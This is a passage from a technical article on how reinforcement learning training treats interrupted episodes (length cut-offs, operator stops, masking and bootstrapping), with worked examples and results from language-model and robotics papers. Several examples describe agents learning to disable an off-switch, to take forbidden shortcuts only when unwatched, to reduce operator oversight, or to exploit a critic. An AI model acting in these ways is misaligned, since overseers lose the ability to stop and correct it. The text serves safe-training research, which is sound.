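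The study's reward suggests how strong that pressure can be. A correct answer earned 1, and any response that ended with an answer in the required format earned an extra 0.05. Suppose that none of the eight responses to a hard problem is correct, but seven finish in the right format and score 0.05 each, while one is cut off and scores 0. GRPO divides each score's distance from the mean by the standard deviation, which is tiny here, so the cut-off response gets an advantage of about −2.65, the same as if the others had earned 1 each. On problems the model can't solve at all, it therefore learns only to finish in time.

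Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, used the cut-off to make a model more concise. They trained a verbose reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters using GRPO under a limit of 8,192 tokens, down from its original window of 32,768. Over 45 per cent of responses hit the limit at first, and more than 10 per cent still did after 200 steps. Hard problems were affected most. Over 75 per cent of responses to problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, exceeded 8,192 tokens, compared with 15 per cent for the easier MATH500 set.

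The table gives results for three limits, with averages over four mathematics benchmarks. The last row shows a different method, which gives a bonus for correct answers of up to 8,192 tokens and hardly ever cuts a response off.

| Training | AIME accuracy (%) | AIME tokens | Average accuracy (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 28.9 | 15,956 | 56.9 | 10,177 |
| Cut-off at 8,192 | 24.8 | 4,465 | 55.3 | 2,915 |
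| Cut-off at 6,144 | 20.2 | 2,821 | 52.3 | 2,009 |
| Cut-off at 4,096 | 19.2 | 2,481 | 49.4 | 1,646 |
| Bonus up to 8,192 | 31.5 | 6,589 | 60.2 | 4,509 |

The comparison doesn't include a model trained the same way without a limit, so some of the shortening could come from the training itself. But responses get shorter with each tighter limit, which suggests the cut-off is a major cause.

The model also shortened its responses far more than it had to. On MATH500 they averaged 1,795 tokens, less than a quarter of the limit. Words such as "wait" and "recheck" became rarer, so the model dropped some of the checking of its own work. Liu and colleagues regard much of that checking as needless repetition, but the training didn't specify what to cut, and accuracy on AIME fell.

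That loss shows a limit of the case for counting the cut-off. The tests must have allowed much longer responses than training did, because the original model averaged almost 16,000 tokens on AIME. The trained model therefore had room to reason for longer and didn't use it. Its shorter responses might well have been an advantage under a real cap of 8,192 tokens, but here the model was still following a training restriction that no longer applied. A model with 7 billion parameters, trained under the same limit, lost less, falling from 73.3 to 72.2 per cent on average while its responses shrank by more than half.

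### Soft length penalties

A hard cut-off is a crude signal. Of two equally sound solutions, one that finishes just before the limit scores as correct, and one that needs a few more tokens scores as wrong. *DAPO* (2025), a widely copied training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, calls this reward noise that can confuse the model about whether its reasoning was valid. Its remedy, apart from masking, is a penalty that begins before the limit and grows with the length $|y|$ of the response:

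$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0, & |y| \le L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} \\ \dfrac{(L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}}) - |y|}{L_{\text{cache}}}, & L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} < |y| \le L_{\max} \\ -1, & |y| > L_{\max}. \end{cases}$$

*DAPO* sets $L_{\max}$ to 20,480 tokens and the penalty zone $L_{\text{cache}}$ to the last 4,096 of them. It adds the penalty to a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway through the zone, therefore scores 0.5, which is lower than a shorter correct answer but higher than any wrong one. A response that reaches the cap without an answer scores −2.

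This is the same approach as scoring a cut-off as failure, except that the designer states the penalty for length explicitly. *DAPO* added its changes to GRPO one after another. Masking raised the AIME score from 30 to 36, and the soft penalty, added later, raised it from 38 to 41, so the two gains aren't directly comparable. According to the documentation of the training library verl, which kalomaze quotes, the best run used the penalty without the mask.

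Developers still use the method. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to write database queries, starts the penalty at 6,000 tokens and increases it to −0.5 at 8,000. *FLOORA* (2026), which trains a model to design floor plans, stresses that the penalty does not reward brevity as such, because responses shorter than the penalty zone lose nothing.

Penalties that start at the first token have a much larger effect. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) scored cut-off responses as 0 and subtracted up to half a point in proportion to length. On a two-way classification task about flawed stories, the average response shrank from about 115 tokens to 17, and accuracy rose from 88.7 to 91.9 per cent. The paper suggests such a penalty would be harder to balance in long-form writing.

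*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), however, found that adding a length penalty to the reward consistently lowered task performance, whatever its strength, while multiplying the reward by a length factor did not. One likely reason is that an added penalty rewards shorter wrong answers more than longer ones, so from a group with no correct answers the model learns only to be brief. Liu and colleagues' bonus avoids this because only correct answers can receive it.

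### When the policy can influence the stop

Operators usually stop an agent because of what it was doing, which is a further argument for counting the stop. If somebody stops a robot whenever it heads for a worker, low scores for those episodes teach it to keep clear of workers. Masking the episodes would prevent the robot from learning this from the stops.

The objection is that the same low scores can teach something else. Let $x$ be the probability that the agent does something that calls for a stop, and $y$ the probability that the operator then notices and manages to stop it. An episode escapes interruption with probability $p = 1 - xy$. If interrupted episodes score 0, the term that trains the agent to avoid interruption becomes

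$$m\,\nabla p = -m\,\big(y\,\nabla x + x\,\nabla y\big).$$

The first part trains the agent to avoid the behaviour that prompts stops. The second trains it to make the operator less able to see what the agent is doing or to intervene. Both raise the average score, and which one has more effect depends largely on what the policy can change more easily. In the button example, the agent's work did not affect how often the operator interrupted it, so the agent could raise $p$ only by disabling the button. A developer who copied the soft length penalty and gave the agent a fixed penalty for every stop would strengthen both parts.

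Under a token limit, $y$ is 1 whatever the model does, so the model can avoid being cut off only by writing shorter responses. Learning to do so is not evidence of resistance to an operator, because the models that Liu and colleagues trained had no operator to resist and no means of moving the limit. Their results support the narrower claim that if a policy occasionally produces a behaviour that makes a reward-reducing stop less likely, policy-gradient training can reinforce that behaviour within a few hundred steps. The A2C agent that learned to press the off-switch button in a small grid is more direct evidence about resistance, though it is much less like a language model.

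Pardo and colleagues' advice to show the agent its remaining time also becomes awkward when an operator causes the interruption. Instead of a clock, the agent would need to see whatever predicts a stop, such as whether anyone is watching and what they tend to object to. An agent without this information learns an average over watched and unwatched situations, but one that has it can plan around the operator, as the car plans around the clock, and take the forbidden shortcut only when nobody is watching. The evolution strategy in Langlois and Everitt's supervisor experiment did much the same.

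## The case for bootstrapping, or learning as if the episode had continued

Learning to plan around interruptions makes sense only if the interruptions will continue, and many will not. A programmer resets a simulated robot every few seconds to put it on new terrain, but nobody will do that to the real robot. An operator may stop a coding agent many times during a trial and then leave it alone once it is in use. Pardo and colleagues recommend estimating the rewards the agent would have collected without the interruption in such cases, and adding that estimate to the return.

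### Partial-episode bootstrapping

Suppose an episode stops at step $T$ in a state $S_T$ from which the agent could have continued. The rewards up to that point are known, and the value of $S_T$ covers the rest, so the value of an earlier state $s$ is

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[G_{t:T} + \gamma^{T-t}\, v_\pi(S_T) \mid S_t = s\big].$$

Pardo and colleagues replace the unknown $v_\pi(S_T)$ with the critic's estimate and call the method partial-episode bootstrapping. Suppose a robot has collected 3 points in 20 steps when it reaches the time limit, and the critic's estimate of the return from there is 10. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the estimated return for the whole episode is $3 + 0.99^{20} \times 10$, or about 11.2. Treating the time-out as an ordinary ending would give 3.

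A critic that learns from one step at a time needs the same correction. After a reward $r$ and a move to state $s'$, its target is

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task itself ended,} \\ r + \gamma V(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time-out.} \end{cases}$$

In code, this can be a one-word change. The example code in Gymnasium's documentation multiplies the value of the next state by (1 − terminated), and the documentation marks the older version, which uses "done" instead of "terminated", as incorrect. But someone still has to decide which stops count as terminations. Gymnasium's examples of truncation include a robot that goes out of bounds. If training bootstraps there, the robot loses nothing by leaving the area. That is harmless if the boundary is only the edge of the simulation, but not if it represents the edge of a road.

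Pardo and colleagues consider the method valid for any early stop that is not part of the task, which would include a stop by an operator. The method can also handle interruptions that force the agent's actions. Training code can end the record when the operator takes over and use the critic's value for that state, which keeps the forced steps and their rewards out of the return. Safe Sarsa does something similar when it continues from the base policy's action instead of the executed one.

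### Experiments with time limits

Pardo and colleagues first tried the method on their two-goal grid with its 3-step episodes. Q-learning with bootstrapping at the time limit learned to head for the larger goal from everywhere, including cells too far away for the agent to reach it in one episode. A cell five moves from that goal is worth about 43, whereas stepping onto the smaller goal is worth 19. No single episode covers the whole route from such a cell, but episodes start in random cells, so the value of the goal can spread outwards a few cells at a time.

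They then trained PPO on two simulated bodies, the one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker, in episodes of 300 steps, and tested it for up to a million steps. Across ten random seeds, PPO with bootstrapping significantly outperformed standard PPO, even when the standard version trained with the usual limit of 1,000 steps. When the limit was part of the task, the hopper had thrown itself forward at the end. With bootstrapping, it learned to hop for at least a million steps, even when its training episodes lasted only 200.

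The gap was also large on a task with no natural end, where a ball pushes a cube to a target that moves after each success. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, and test episodes lasted 1,000. Without bootstrapping, an agent gets no credit for leaving the cube well placed for the next target when time runs out.

Bootstrapping also matters for learners that store and reuse old experience. In a grid with a 200-step limit, Q-learning got much worse as its store of past experience grew, but with bootstrapping the size of the store made almost no difference. Pardo and colleagues argue that the decline happens because time-outs depend on how the agent behaves, so records of old time-outs become misleading as the agent changes. Records of old interruptions should become misleading in the same way.

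Later robotics work mostly confirms the benefit. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train thousands of simulated copies of ANYmal, a four-legged robot, and reset each copy after 20 seconds. The critic can learn to predict falls from the robot's posture, but not time-outs, because its input contains no clock. Bootstrapping at time-outs greatly reduced the critic's error and raised the total reward by roughly 10 to 20 per cent, on both flat and rough ground.

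In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, however, the treatment of time-outs did not seem to affect performance. Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated bodies to compare design choices, and they think time-outs probably didn't matter because the limit of 1,000 steps was so long. The length alone can't explain the difference, though, since ANYmal's 20 seconds at 50 decisions per second also come to 1,000 steps. Training time may have contributed, because a robot that still falls over early seldom reaches its time limit, and Andrychowicz and colleagues stopped after one or two million steps, while the main ANYmal runs took almost 150 million.

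But one of the five bodies, HalfCheetah, has no rule that ends an episode when it falls, so its episodes always reach the time limit. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant gains from bootstrapping on HalfCheetah with TD3, an off-policy algorithm. The benefit evidently depends on the algorithm and the training set-up as well as on how often episodes time out.

Bootstrapping can also be the wrong choice. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), a legged robot earned its task reward only at the end of an episode, and both the policy and the critic received the remaining time as input. Removing the bootstrapping made training more stable. The deadline was part of the task, so there was no later reward to estimate.

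All these studies measure how well the agent performs. They can't show whether bootstrapping stops an agent from trying to avoid a 20-second reset, because a robot has no way to postpone one. The argument that it does is based on the mathematics of the update.

### How the correction enters a policy gradient

PPO's weighted sum of one-step estimates comes from Schulman and colleagues' generalized advantage estimation. For an episode that stops after $l$ steps,

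$$\hat A_t = \sum_{k=0}^{l-1-t} (\gamma\lambda)^k\, \delta_{t+k}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

Each residual $\delta_t$ is one of those estimates. The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much later residuals contribute to the advantage of an earlier action.

Consider a language model that earns 1 for a right answer, with $\gamma = 1$. Its reasoning is going well, and the critic gives it a 70 per cent chance of success, so $V = 0.7$. Then something cuts the response off. If training treats the cut as a termination, there is no reward and no next state, and the last residual is

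$$\delta_{l-1} = 0 + 0 - V(s_{l-1}) = -0.7.$$

Without bootstrapping, the update penalizes the last token as if it were a serious mistake. Bootstrapping makes the residual $V(s_l) - V(s_{l-1})$, which is close to 0 because one more token seldom changes the chance of success by much.

For a token $k$ positions before the last one, the difference between the two treatments is scaled by $(\gamma\lambda)^k$. The table shows how much advantage a token loses when training treats the cut as a termination, assuming the critic's value is 0.7 before and after the last token.

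| Tokens before the last one | Loss with $\lambda = 0.95$ | Loss with $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.70 |

With $\lambda = 1$, every token before the cut takes the full loss, much as in GRPO, which has no critic to supply the missing value. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the loss is almost gone a hundred tokens before the cut. This protection doesn't last if the critic is also trained on the zeros, because its estimates then start to fall before the cut, which produces negative residuals further back in the response.

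The button example shows what bootstrapping does to the incentive. Working earns 1 but is interrupted half the time, and disabling the button first earns 0.9. If training gives interrupted work the critic's value $V$ instead of 0, the average score for working is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5\,V$. The direction of training is the difference between the two plans:

$$0.5 + 0.5\,V - 0.9 = 0.5\,V - 0.4.$$

With $V = 0$ this is the earlier derivative of $-0.40$. An accurate critic estimates the return from uninterrupted work as $V = 1$, which gives $+0.10$, the same derivative as without interruptions. The sign changes at $V = 0.8$, so the critic can underestimate the return by up to 0.2 before training favours disabling the button again. This margin shrinks as interruptions become more common. If the operator stopped nine episodes in ten, the critic's estimate would have to be above about 0.89.

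### Three ways to train the critic

Whether the critic learns that value depends on its training data. A developer who corrects the policy's advantages may still train the critic on a return of 0 for every interrupted episode. In the button example, half the work episodes then have a return of 1 and half have 0, so the critic learns $V = 0.5$. Interrupted work scores 0.5 and work as a whole averages 0.75, still below 0.9. The direction of training is $-0.15$, so the agent still learns to disable the button.

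*Bridging the Gap* (2026), a paper on legged robots, describes the same bias when a critic learns from time-outs as if they were failures. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026), which evaluates policies for robot arms, calls it truncation bias. It finds that the bias is more severe for policies that often recover from mistakes, because such a policy may well have been about to succeed when its time ran out.

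The remedy is to bootstrap in the critic's targets too. An interrupted episode then contributes the critic's own estimate instead of 0, and in the button example learning settles where

$$V = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5\,V,$$

which gives $V = 1$. The critic gets there gradually. Starting from 0.5, it moves to 0.75, then 0.875, and each full round of learning halves the remaining error. If the operator stopped nine episodes in ten, each round would remove only a tenth of the error, and it would take about 22 rounds to make the error ten times smaller.

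If the operator stopped every episode, the equation would become $V = V$, which any number satisfies. Orseau and Armstrong's requirement that some interruptions fail rules out this case, but a fixed length limit on a language model does not rule it out. For a robot without a clock, the posture it is in when time runs out also occurs in the middle of other episodes, so the critic can learn what usually follows. A language model's state is its whole text so far, and no text at the limit continues in training, so the critic can only extrapolate from shorter responses that finished.

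A third option is to train the critic only on episodes that finished. In the button example this works immediately, because the operator's stops are random and every finished work episode earns 1.

| Critic's training data | $V$ | Average score for working | Direction of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns with zeros for interruptions | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.15 |
| Bootstrapped targets | 1 | 1 | +0.10 |
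| Finished episodes only | 1 | 1 | +0.10 |

Real operators interrupt jobs selectively, and length limits have a similar effect because long responses are more often wrong. Suppose 50 out of 100 jobs go smoothly and would earn 1 each if finished, while the other 50 run into trouble and would earn 0.4 each. The true average is 0.7. The operator stops 10 of the smooth jobs and 40 of the troubled ones. That leaves 40 smooth and 10 troubled jobs to finish, with an average of 0.88. A critic that learns only from these will overestimate the value of starting a job by 0.18.

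Bootstrapped targets can avoid this error. If the critic's input shows that a job is in trouble, the critic learns a value of 0.4 for that state from the few troubled jobs that finished. Each stopped job then enters the average at the value of the state where it stopped, so the estimated value of starting a job is 0.7. But if the operator can see trouble that the critic's input does not show, the critic gives all stopped jobs the same value, and its estimate settles at 0.88 again.

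Reweighting could also correct for missing data. *PS-PPO* (2026) cuts responses at random points and divides each remaining token's contribution to the update by the probability that the token would survive the cut. The average update is then the same as without cuts. This requires every token to have a known, nonzero chance of surviving, and nobody knows those chances when a human operator does the interrupting.

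### Truncated PPO

The closest large-scale use of these ideas in a language model is *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), from the Chinese technology company ByteDance. The method is meant to make training more efficient. Ordinary PPO waits until every response in a batch is complete, so a few very long responses can leave hardware idle. Truncated PPO stops generation after a fixed window of tokens and updates the policy using the tokens generated so far.

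In each training step, the model extends every response in the batch by at most one window. New prompts then replace the finished responses, and unfinished ones continue in the next step from where they stopped. The policy trains on the tokens written in the current step, whether or not the response is complete.

To compute advantages for an unfinished response, the method assumes that the next, unseen state has the same value as the last one, $V(s_l) = V(s_{l-1})$. With no discounting and no reward yet, the last residual is 0. The rest of the formula for generalized advantage estimation is unchanged. The paper's justification is that a single token doesn't change the value significantly. The method can also leave some of the newest tokens out of the policy update, because their estimates can be noisy.

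That assumption would be less safe for an agent whose actions are whole commands. A command that deletes a directory can completely change a task's prospects, and may be why the operator stepped in. Setting the last residual to 0 ignores the command's effect, but a critic that evaluates the resulting state can still capture it.

Truncated PPO trains its critic only on completed responses, with their actual returns, to keep the critic's own errors out of its targets. It largely avoids the selection bias this could cause, because it resumes unfinished responses. A long response therefore reaches the critic's training data a few steps later than a short one, whereas an episode that an operator stops for good would never reach it.

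The experiment used the open model Qwen2.5-32B, with a window of 8,000 tokens, an overall limit of 24,000 tokens and $\lambda = 0.95$. The trained model scored 61.88 per cent on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts per problem. According to the paper, the method matches PPO with responses of up to 20,000 tokens and takes 60 per cent less wall-clock time.

Response length during training rose, fell for a while, then recovered and settled above the length that ordinary PPO reached. A penalty on hitting the window would have pushed towards shorter responses, so this is at least consistent with a neutral treatment of the cut. It is weak evidence, because a response that hits the window continues in the next step and can still earn its reward, so it loses nothing anyway. The experiments did not test whether the model learned to avoid or seek the cut, and they involved no operator.

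*Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a real interruption because its cut-off responses do not resume. The researchers trained a critic alongside a model with 4 billion parameters, then froze the critic and used it in place of the answer checker. The critic's value at the last token, corrected for length and rounded to 0 or 1, became the reward for every response, finished or not. Under a limit of 4,096 tokens, about half the responses in each batch remained unfinished.

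In tests with up to 12,288 tokens, this model averaged 47.6 per cent over training. PPO with the real checker averaged 46.6 per cent with the same limit and 48.3 per cent with a limit of 5,120 tokens. The differences are small and each figure comes from a single run. Still, training ran for 310 steps without collapsing, even with half the outcomes missing, which suggests that a good critic can replace much of the unobserved reward.

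### When the critic is wrong

Operators tend to step in when something unusual is happening, and the critic has the least training data on what follows those states. Li and colleagues measured how well their critic judged unfinished work. Given a successful and a failed attempt at the same problem, it ranked the successful one higher 84 per cent of the time after 4,096 tokens, but only 60 per cent after 1,024. After 256 tokens it was close to chance, although it already distinguished hard problems from easy ones.

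Such a critic is not necessarily biased against interruption. If it gives an early stop the average score for that problem, being stopped does not lower the agent's score on average, but training gets little information about whether the interrupted work was any good. The results were much worse when Li and colleagues trained under a limit of 1,024 tokens, which only 0.7 per cent of responses finished within. The share of problems solved within the limit rose from 5.5 to 19.3 per cent, while accuracy in tests that allowed longer responses fell from 49.1 to 39.1 per cent. The model had adapted to the cut-off, which is what bootstrapping is meant to prevent. This run used the critic's raw score as the reward, and that score favoured short responses, so the critic's inaccurate scoring of early text may not be the only cause.

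Developers can check a critic by letting a sample of interrupted episodes continue. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) generated continuations from truncated responses and measured how often they reached the right answer. Many responses with wrong final answers contained reasoning that was leading to a right one. Developers can compare the critic's values at the points of interruption with such success rates to see the size and direction of any error. The check takes extra computation, and for a physical agent it requires a simulator or an operator willing to let the agent continue.

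Errors in the agent's favour are more dangerous than random ones. If the critic overestimates a state, an agent that gets itself stopped there receives more than it would by continuing. Ordinary training corrects an overestimate because the agent goes on to collect the real, lower reward. Interruption prevents that correction, so the overestimate can persist as long as the agent is always stopped in time. The agent then learns to seek interruption, which is the opposite of the incentive in the button example.

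Li and colleagues saw policies exploit their critic in a similar way. Among responses to the same problem with the same outcome, the critic scored longer ones lower. When they used its raw score as the reward, responses became 73 per cent shorter within 100 steps as the model stopped reasoning. When they corrected the score for length but did not round it, accuracy on AIME 2026 rose early to 29.2 per cent, compared with a best of 25.0 per cent for ordinary PPO, but later declined. Eventually, nearly every response in that run hit the length limit, and the model still received the critic's score.

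This is a harsher test than ordinary bootstrapping, in which finished episodes keep their real rewards and the critic continues to learn. Rounding the corrected score to 0 or 1 kept training stable, since the policy gained nothing by pushing a score further above the threshold. But rounding did not remove the problem entirely. At the start, the share of responses the critic accepted was at most one percentage point above the share that were correct, and after 300 steps it was about 5 points above.

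Even with a perfect critic, bootstrapping assigns fair credit to the steps before an interruption but gives the agent no practice at the steps after it. If an operator always stops a robot before the last stage of a job, the robot may learn that the job is worth starting and still be unable to finish it. Pardo and colleagues acknowledge that short episodes from a fixed starting point may never reach parts of the task, and suggest starting episodes from varied states. A robot could begin some episodes halfway through the job, and a language model could begin from a partly written response, as it does when Truncated PPO resumes one. An operator who stopped an agent because it was about to do damage will not want it to resume from that point, except in a simulation or on a copy of the files.

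## The case for masking, or learning nothing from the interruption

Bootstrapping needs an estimate of the reward the agent would have earned without the interruption, and the critic that supplies it is least reliable where operators tend to step in. Masking needs no such estimate because it leaves the interrupted part of the record out of the policy update. The training code only needs labels showing which steps or episodes an interruption affected.

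Developers can drop either the steps that an operator forced or the whole episode from training. Dropping the forced steps prevents training from treating the operator's actions as the agent's own. Dropping the episode also removes the interrupted return, which is the source of the incentive, but it changes which episodes the agent learns from.

### Dropping the steps the agent did not choose

Suppose the record labels every takeover. In Orseau and Armstrong's model, the probability that a step contains the agent's own choice of action $a$ is $(1-\theta_t I(s))\,\pi(a \mid s)$, and the probability that it contains a forced $a$ is $\theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}(a \mid s)$. A policy gradient needs the derivatives of the logarithms of these probabilities with respect to the policy's parameters:

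$$\nabla \log\big[(1-\theta_t I(s))\,\pi(a \mid s)\big] = \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s), \qquad \nabla \log\big[\theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}(a \mid s)\big] = 0.$$

The second derivative is zero because the policy's parameters do not appear in the expression. A correct gradient therefore has no term for a forced step. Code that includes one can train the agent to imitate whoever took over, such as the operator who forces the robot back from a cliff. Imitation may be useful, but a developer should choose it deliberately.

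Dropping forced steps doesn't change the steps before the takeover, which are still weighted by the interrupted return. Suppose the operator in the button example takes control of a working agent and holds it idle until time runs out. The code drops the idle steps, but the agent's decision to work still scores 0 whenever the operator takes over, so the derivative is still −0.40.

### Why drop the whole episode

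The argument for going further is that an interrupted episode may provide no evidence about the quality of the work. A response that runs out of tokens scores 0 even if its reasoning was sound, and this can affect a large part of the training data. In the first stage of their main run with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, He and colleagues set a limit of about 8,000 tokens, and roughly 40 per cent of responses hit it at the start.

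During the first 100 steps of that run, overall accuracy in training rose while accuracy on finished responses fell sharply. The rise came mainly from a steep drop in the share of cut-off responses. In the decomposition $J = p\,m$, $p$ rose while $m$ fell. Part of the fall in $m$ may be harmless, because a model that starts to finish its attempts at hard problems adds those problems to the finished pool. But He and colleagues tried masking because they wanted training to improve the answers, not merely shorten them. The best-known version is the overlong filtering in *DAPO*, which removes cut-off responses from the policy update.

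The same reasoning applies to some stops by an operator. If someone shuts down every warehouse robot at the end of a shift, an unfinished job reflects the time of day, not the robot's choices. Scoring the job 0 would teach the robot to avoid long jobs in the afternoon, while dropping it from training would not.

### Masking before or after the baseline

GRPO compares each response with its group's average, called the baseline, so a developer has to decide whether interrupted responses count towards it. Masking them before the baseline is computed excludes them from both the baseline and the update, while masking them afterwards excludes them only from the update. According to kalomaze, *DAPO* masks them afterwards.

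The choice looks like a detail of the code, but it changes what training optimizes. Let $c$ be 1 for a finished episode and 0 for an interrupted one, and let $b$ be the baseline. As before, $p$ is the share of episodes that finish, $m$ is their mean reward, and interrupted episodes score 0. Ignoring GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the average update over finished episodes is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[c\,(r-b)\,\nabla \log \pi\big] = \nabla(p\,m) - b\,\nabla p = p\,\nabla m + (m-b)\,\nabla p.$$

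This assumes that the operator's rule for stopping an episode depends only on what happens in it, and not directly on the policy's parameters.

Masking before the baseline makes $b$ the average of the finished episodes, which is $m$. The second term vanishes, leaving

$$p\,\nabla m.$$

Masking after the baseline makes $b$ the average of all episodes, which is $p\,m$, and leaves

$$p\,\nabla m + m(1-p)\,\nabla p.$$

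Masking after computing the baseline keeps a fraction $1-p$ of the avoidance term $m\,\nabla p$. If 40 per cent of episodes end in an interruption, 40 per cent of the pressure to avoid interruption remains. This is because the zero rewards from interrupted episodes lower the group average. An average finished response then scores above the baseline, and training reinforces whatever helped it to finish.

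Schulman and colleagues showed that a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged. This result does not hold under masking, because its proof sums over everything the policy might do and a mask removes part of that sum.

kalomaze objects that *DAPO*'s order introduces two biases, because the excluded responses still affect the baseline while the update treats them as if they had never happened, and that the two interact in ways nobody can interpret. The formula is more encouraging on the second point. For a single prompt, the average effect is a weakened version of the ordinary pressure to finish, and the weakening depends only on how many responses get cut off.

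The button example shows how much the order can matter. At $q = 0.5$, the illustrative group of eight had two uninterrupted work episodes scoring 1, two interrupted ones scoring 0, and four episodes scoring 0.9 in which the policy disabled the button. The table gives each episode's score minus the baseline, or 0 if the mask removes the episode. The last column is the derivative with respect to the probability of choosing "work".

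| Treatment | Uninterrupted work | Interrupted work | Disabling | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | +0.30 | −0.70 | +0.20 | −0.40 |
| Mask after the baseline | +0.30 | 0 | +0.20 | −0.05 |
| Mask before the baseline | +0.067 | 0 | −0.033 | +0.067 |

Masking before the baseline makes the derivative positive at every value of $q$, so the agent learns to work and leave the button alone. If masking comes after the baseline, the derivative is $0.05 - 0.2\,q$, which changes sign at $q = 0.25$. Training settles there, and the agent disables the button in three out of four episodes. That is better than always disabling it, but few operators would accept it.

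### When the operator stops the failures

Masking before the baseline works in the button example because the operator stops work at random, so the finished episodes are representative of the rest. A second constructed example shows what happens when they aren't.

An agent can do a job carefully or take a risky shortcut. The careful method succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and the operator never stops it. The shortcut succeeds 50 per cent of the time, and the operator notices and stops 80 per cent of its failures. A success earns a reward of 1, and a failed or stopped episode earns 0.

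Out of 100 attempts at the shortcut, 50 succeed, the operator stops 40, and 10 fail without being stopped. Masking removes the 40 stopped attempts, so the shortcut succeeds in 50 of the 60 finished episodes. That is 83 per cent, above the careful method's 80. The next table shows the direction of training when the agent chooses each method half the time. Positive numbers favour the shortcut.

| Treatment | Direction of training | Where training ends | Final success rate |
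|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | −0.30 | Always careful | 80% |
| Mask after the baseline | −0.04 | Shortcut in one episode out of six | 75% |
| Mask before the baseline | +0.025 | Always the shortcut | 50% |

The treatment that fixed the button example now gives the worst result. The agent learns a method that fails half the time, and the operator stops 40 per cent of all episodes instead of 20. The update does not reward stops directly, but the agent still learns behaviour that leads to more of them, because interruption removes its failures from the training data.

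A more vigilant operator makes this worse. If the operator stopped only half of the shortcut's failures, its success rate after masking would be 67 per cent, and training would favour the careful method. Training favours the shortcut once the operator stops more than three quarters of its failures. If the operator stopped every failure, the shortcut would succeed in every episode left after masking.

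Scoring the stopped episodes 0 is correct here because they would have failed, but it is wrong in the button example, where the interrupted work would have succeeded. A developer who chooses between scoring stopped episodes 0 and masking them is therefore making a claim about how they would have turned out, even though masking appears to avoid the question.

Orseau and Armstrong's footnote against deleting interrupted histories links to an example with the same structure, *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*. In the starting state, action $a$ is worth $\gamma/3$ and the better action, $b$, is worth $\gamma/2$. Action $a$ leads to state $s_1$, and from there the agent goes to either $s_3$ or $s_4$. Suppose an operator interrupts every visit to $s_3$ and the training code deletes those episodes. In the remaining data, $s_1$ always leads to $s_4$, so its estimated value doubles from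 1/3 to 2/3 and $a$ appears to be worth $2\gamma/3$. The agent switches to $a$ and therefore enters $s_3$ more often.

The bias also remains if a few interruptions fail, as long as the chance of interruption in $s_3$ stays constant and close enough to 1. Letting the agent try everything infinitely often, which is enough for Q-learning, therefore does not remove the bias from a learner that deletes episodes.

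### When deleting interrupted data is safe

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) studies several agents learning at once and proves that deletion can work under certain conditions. Those conditions show what goes wrong above.

The motivating example has two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down, but he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car can therefore learn to drive too close, despite a small penalty, because this keeps Adam from interrupting. Bob never touches his own controls, so making each car safely interruptible by itself would not help. His car learns from the other car's interruptions as if they were part of the environment.

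The remedy that El Mhamdi and colleagues propose is to tell every agent at each step whether anyone was interrupted, and to delete that step from its data if so. They prove that, with this deletion, the learning process no longer depends on the interruptions, provided that three conditions hold:

- each agent receives the interruption signal before it updates its values;
- the learning rule is neutral, meaning that interruptions affect neither the rule itself nor the outcome of a given state and joint action (Q-learning qualifies, while ordinary Sarsa does not);
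- the agents keep exploring enough to try every action in every state infinitely often, despite the interruptions.

The proof also relies on a property of how the interruptions arise. Once the state and the action are known, the chance of an interruption must not depend on what happens next:

$$\mathbb{P}(\Theta \mid y, r, x, a) = \mathbb{P}(\Theta \mid x, a).$$

Here $x$ is the state, $a$ the action, $r$ the reward, $y$ the next state, and $\Theta$ marks an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong's forced actions have this property because the takeover happens before the environment responds. If an operator could wait for the outcome before labeling a step as interrupted, deleting interrupted steps could remove a state from the data entirely. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe that case and cite the same forum example.

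Masking whole episodes breaks this condition almost by design. The agent chooses the shortcut at the start, and the operator decides whether to stop it after seeing how it is going, so the stop depends on the outcome of that first choice. Q-learning could delete only the step at which the operator intervened and keep the earlier step that led into trouble. A policy gradient that relies on complete returns has no value estimate to replace the missing reward, so it has to discard the earlier step too.

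A length limit also violates the condition on exploration, as it does in Orseau and Armstrong's theorems. The proof covers only tables of values. El Mhamdi and colleagues expect that a neural network might overfit the states that interruptions push the agent into. They suggest training more often on data from agents that have not been interrupted for a while, but they do not test this.

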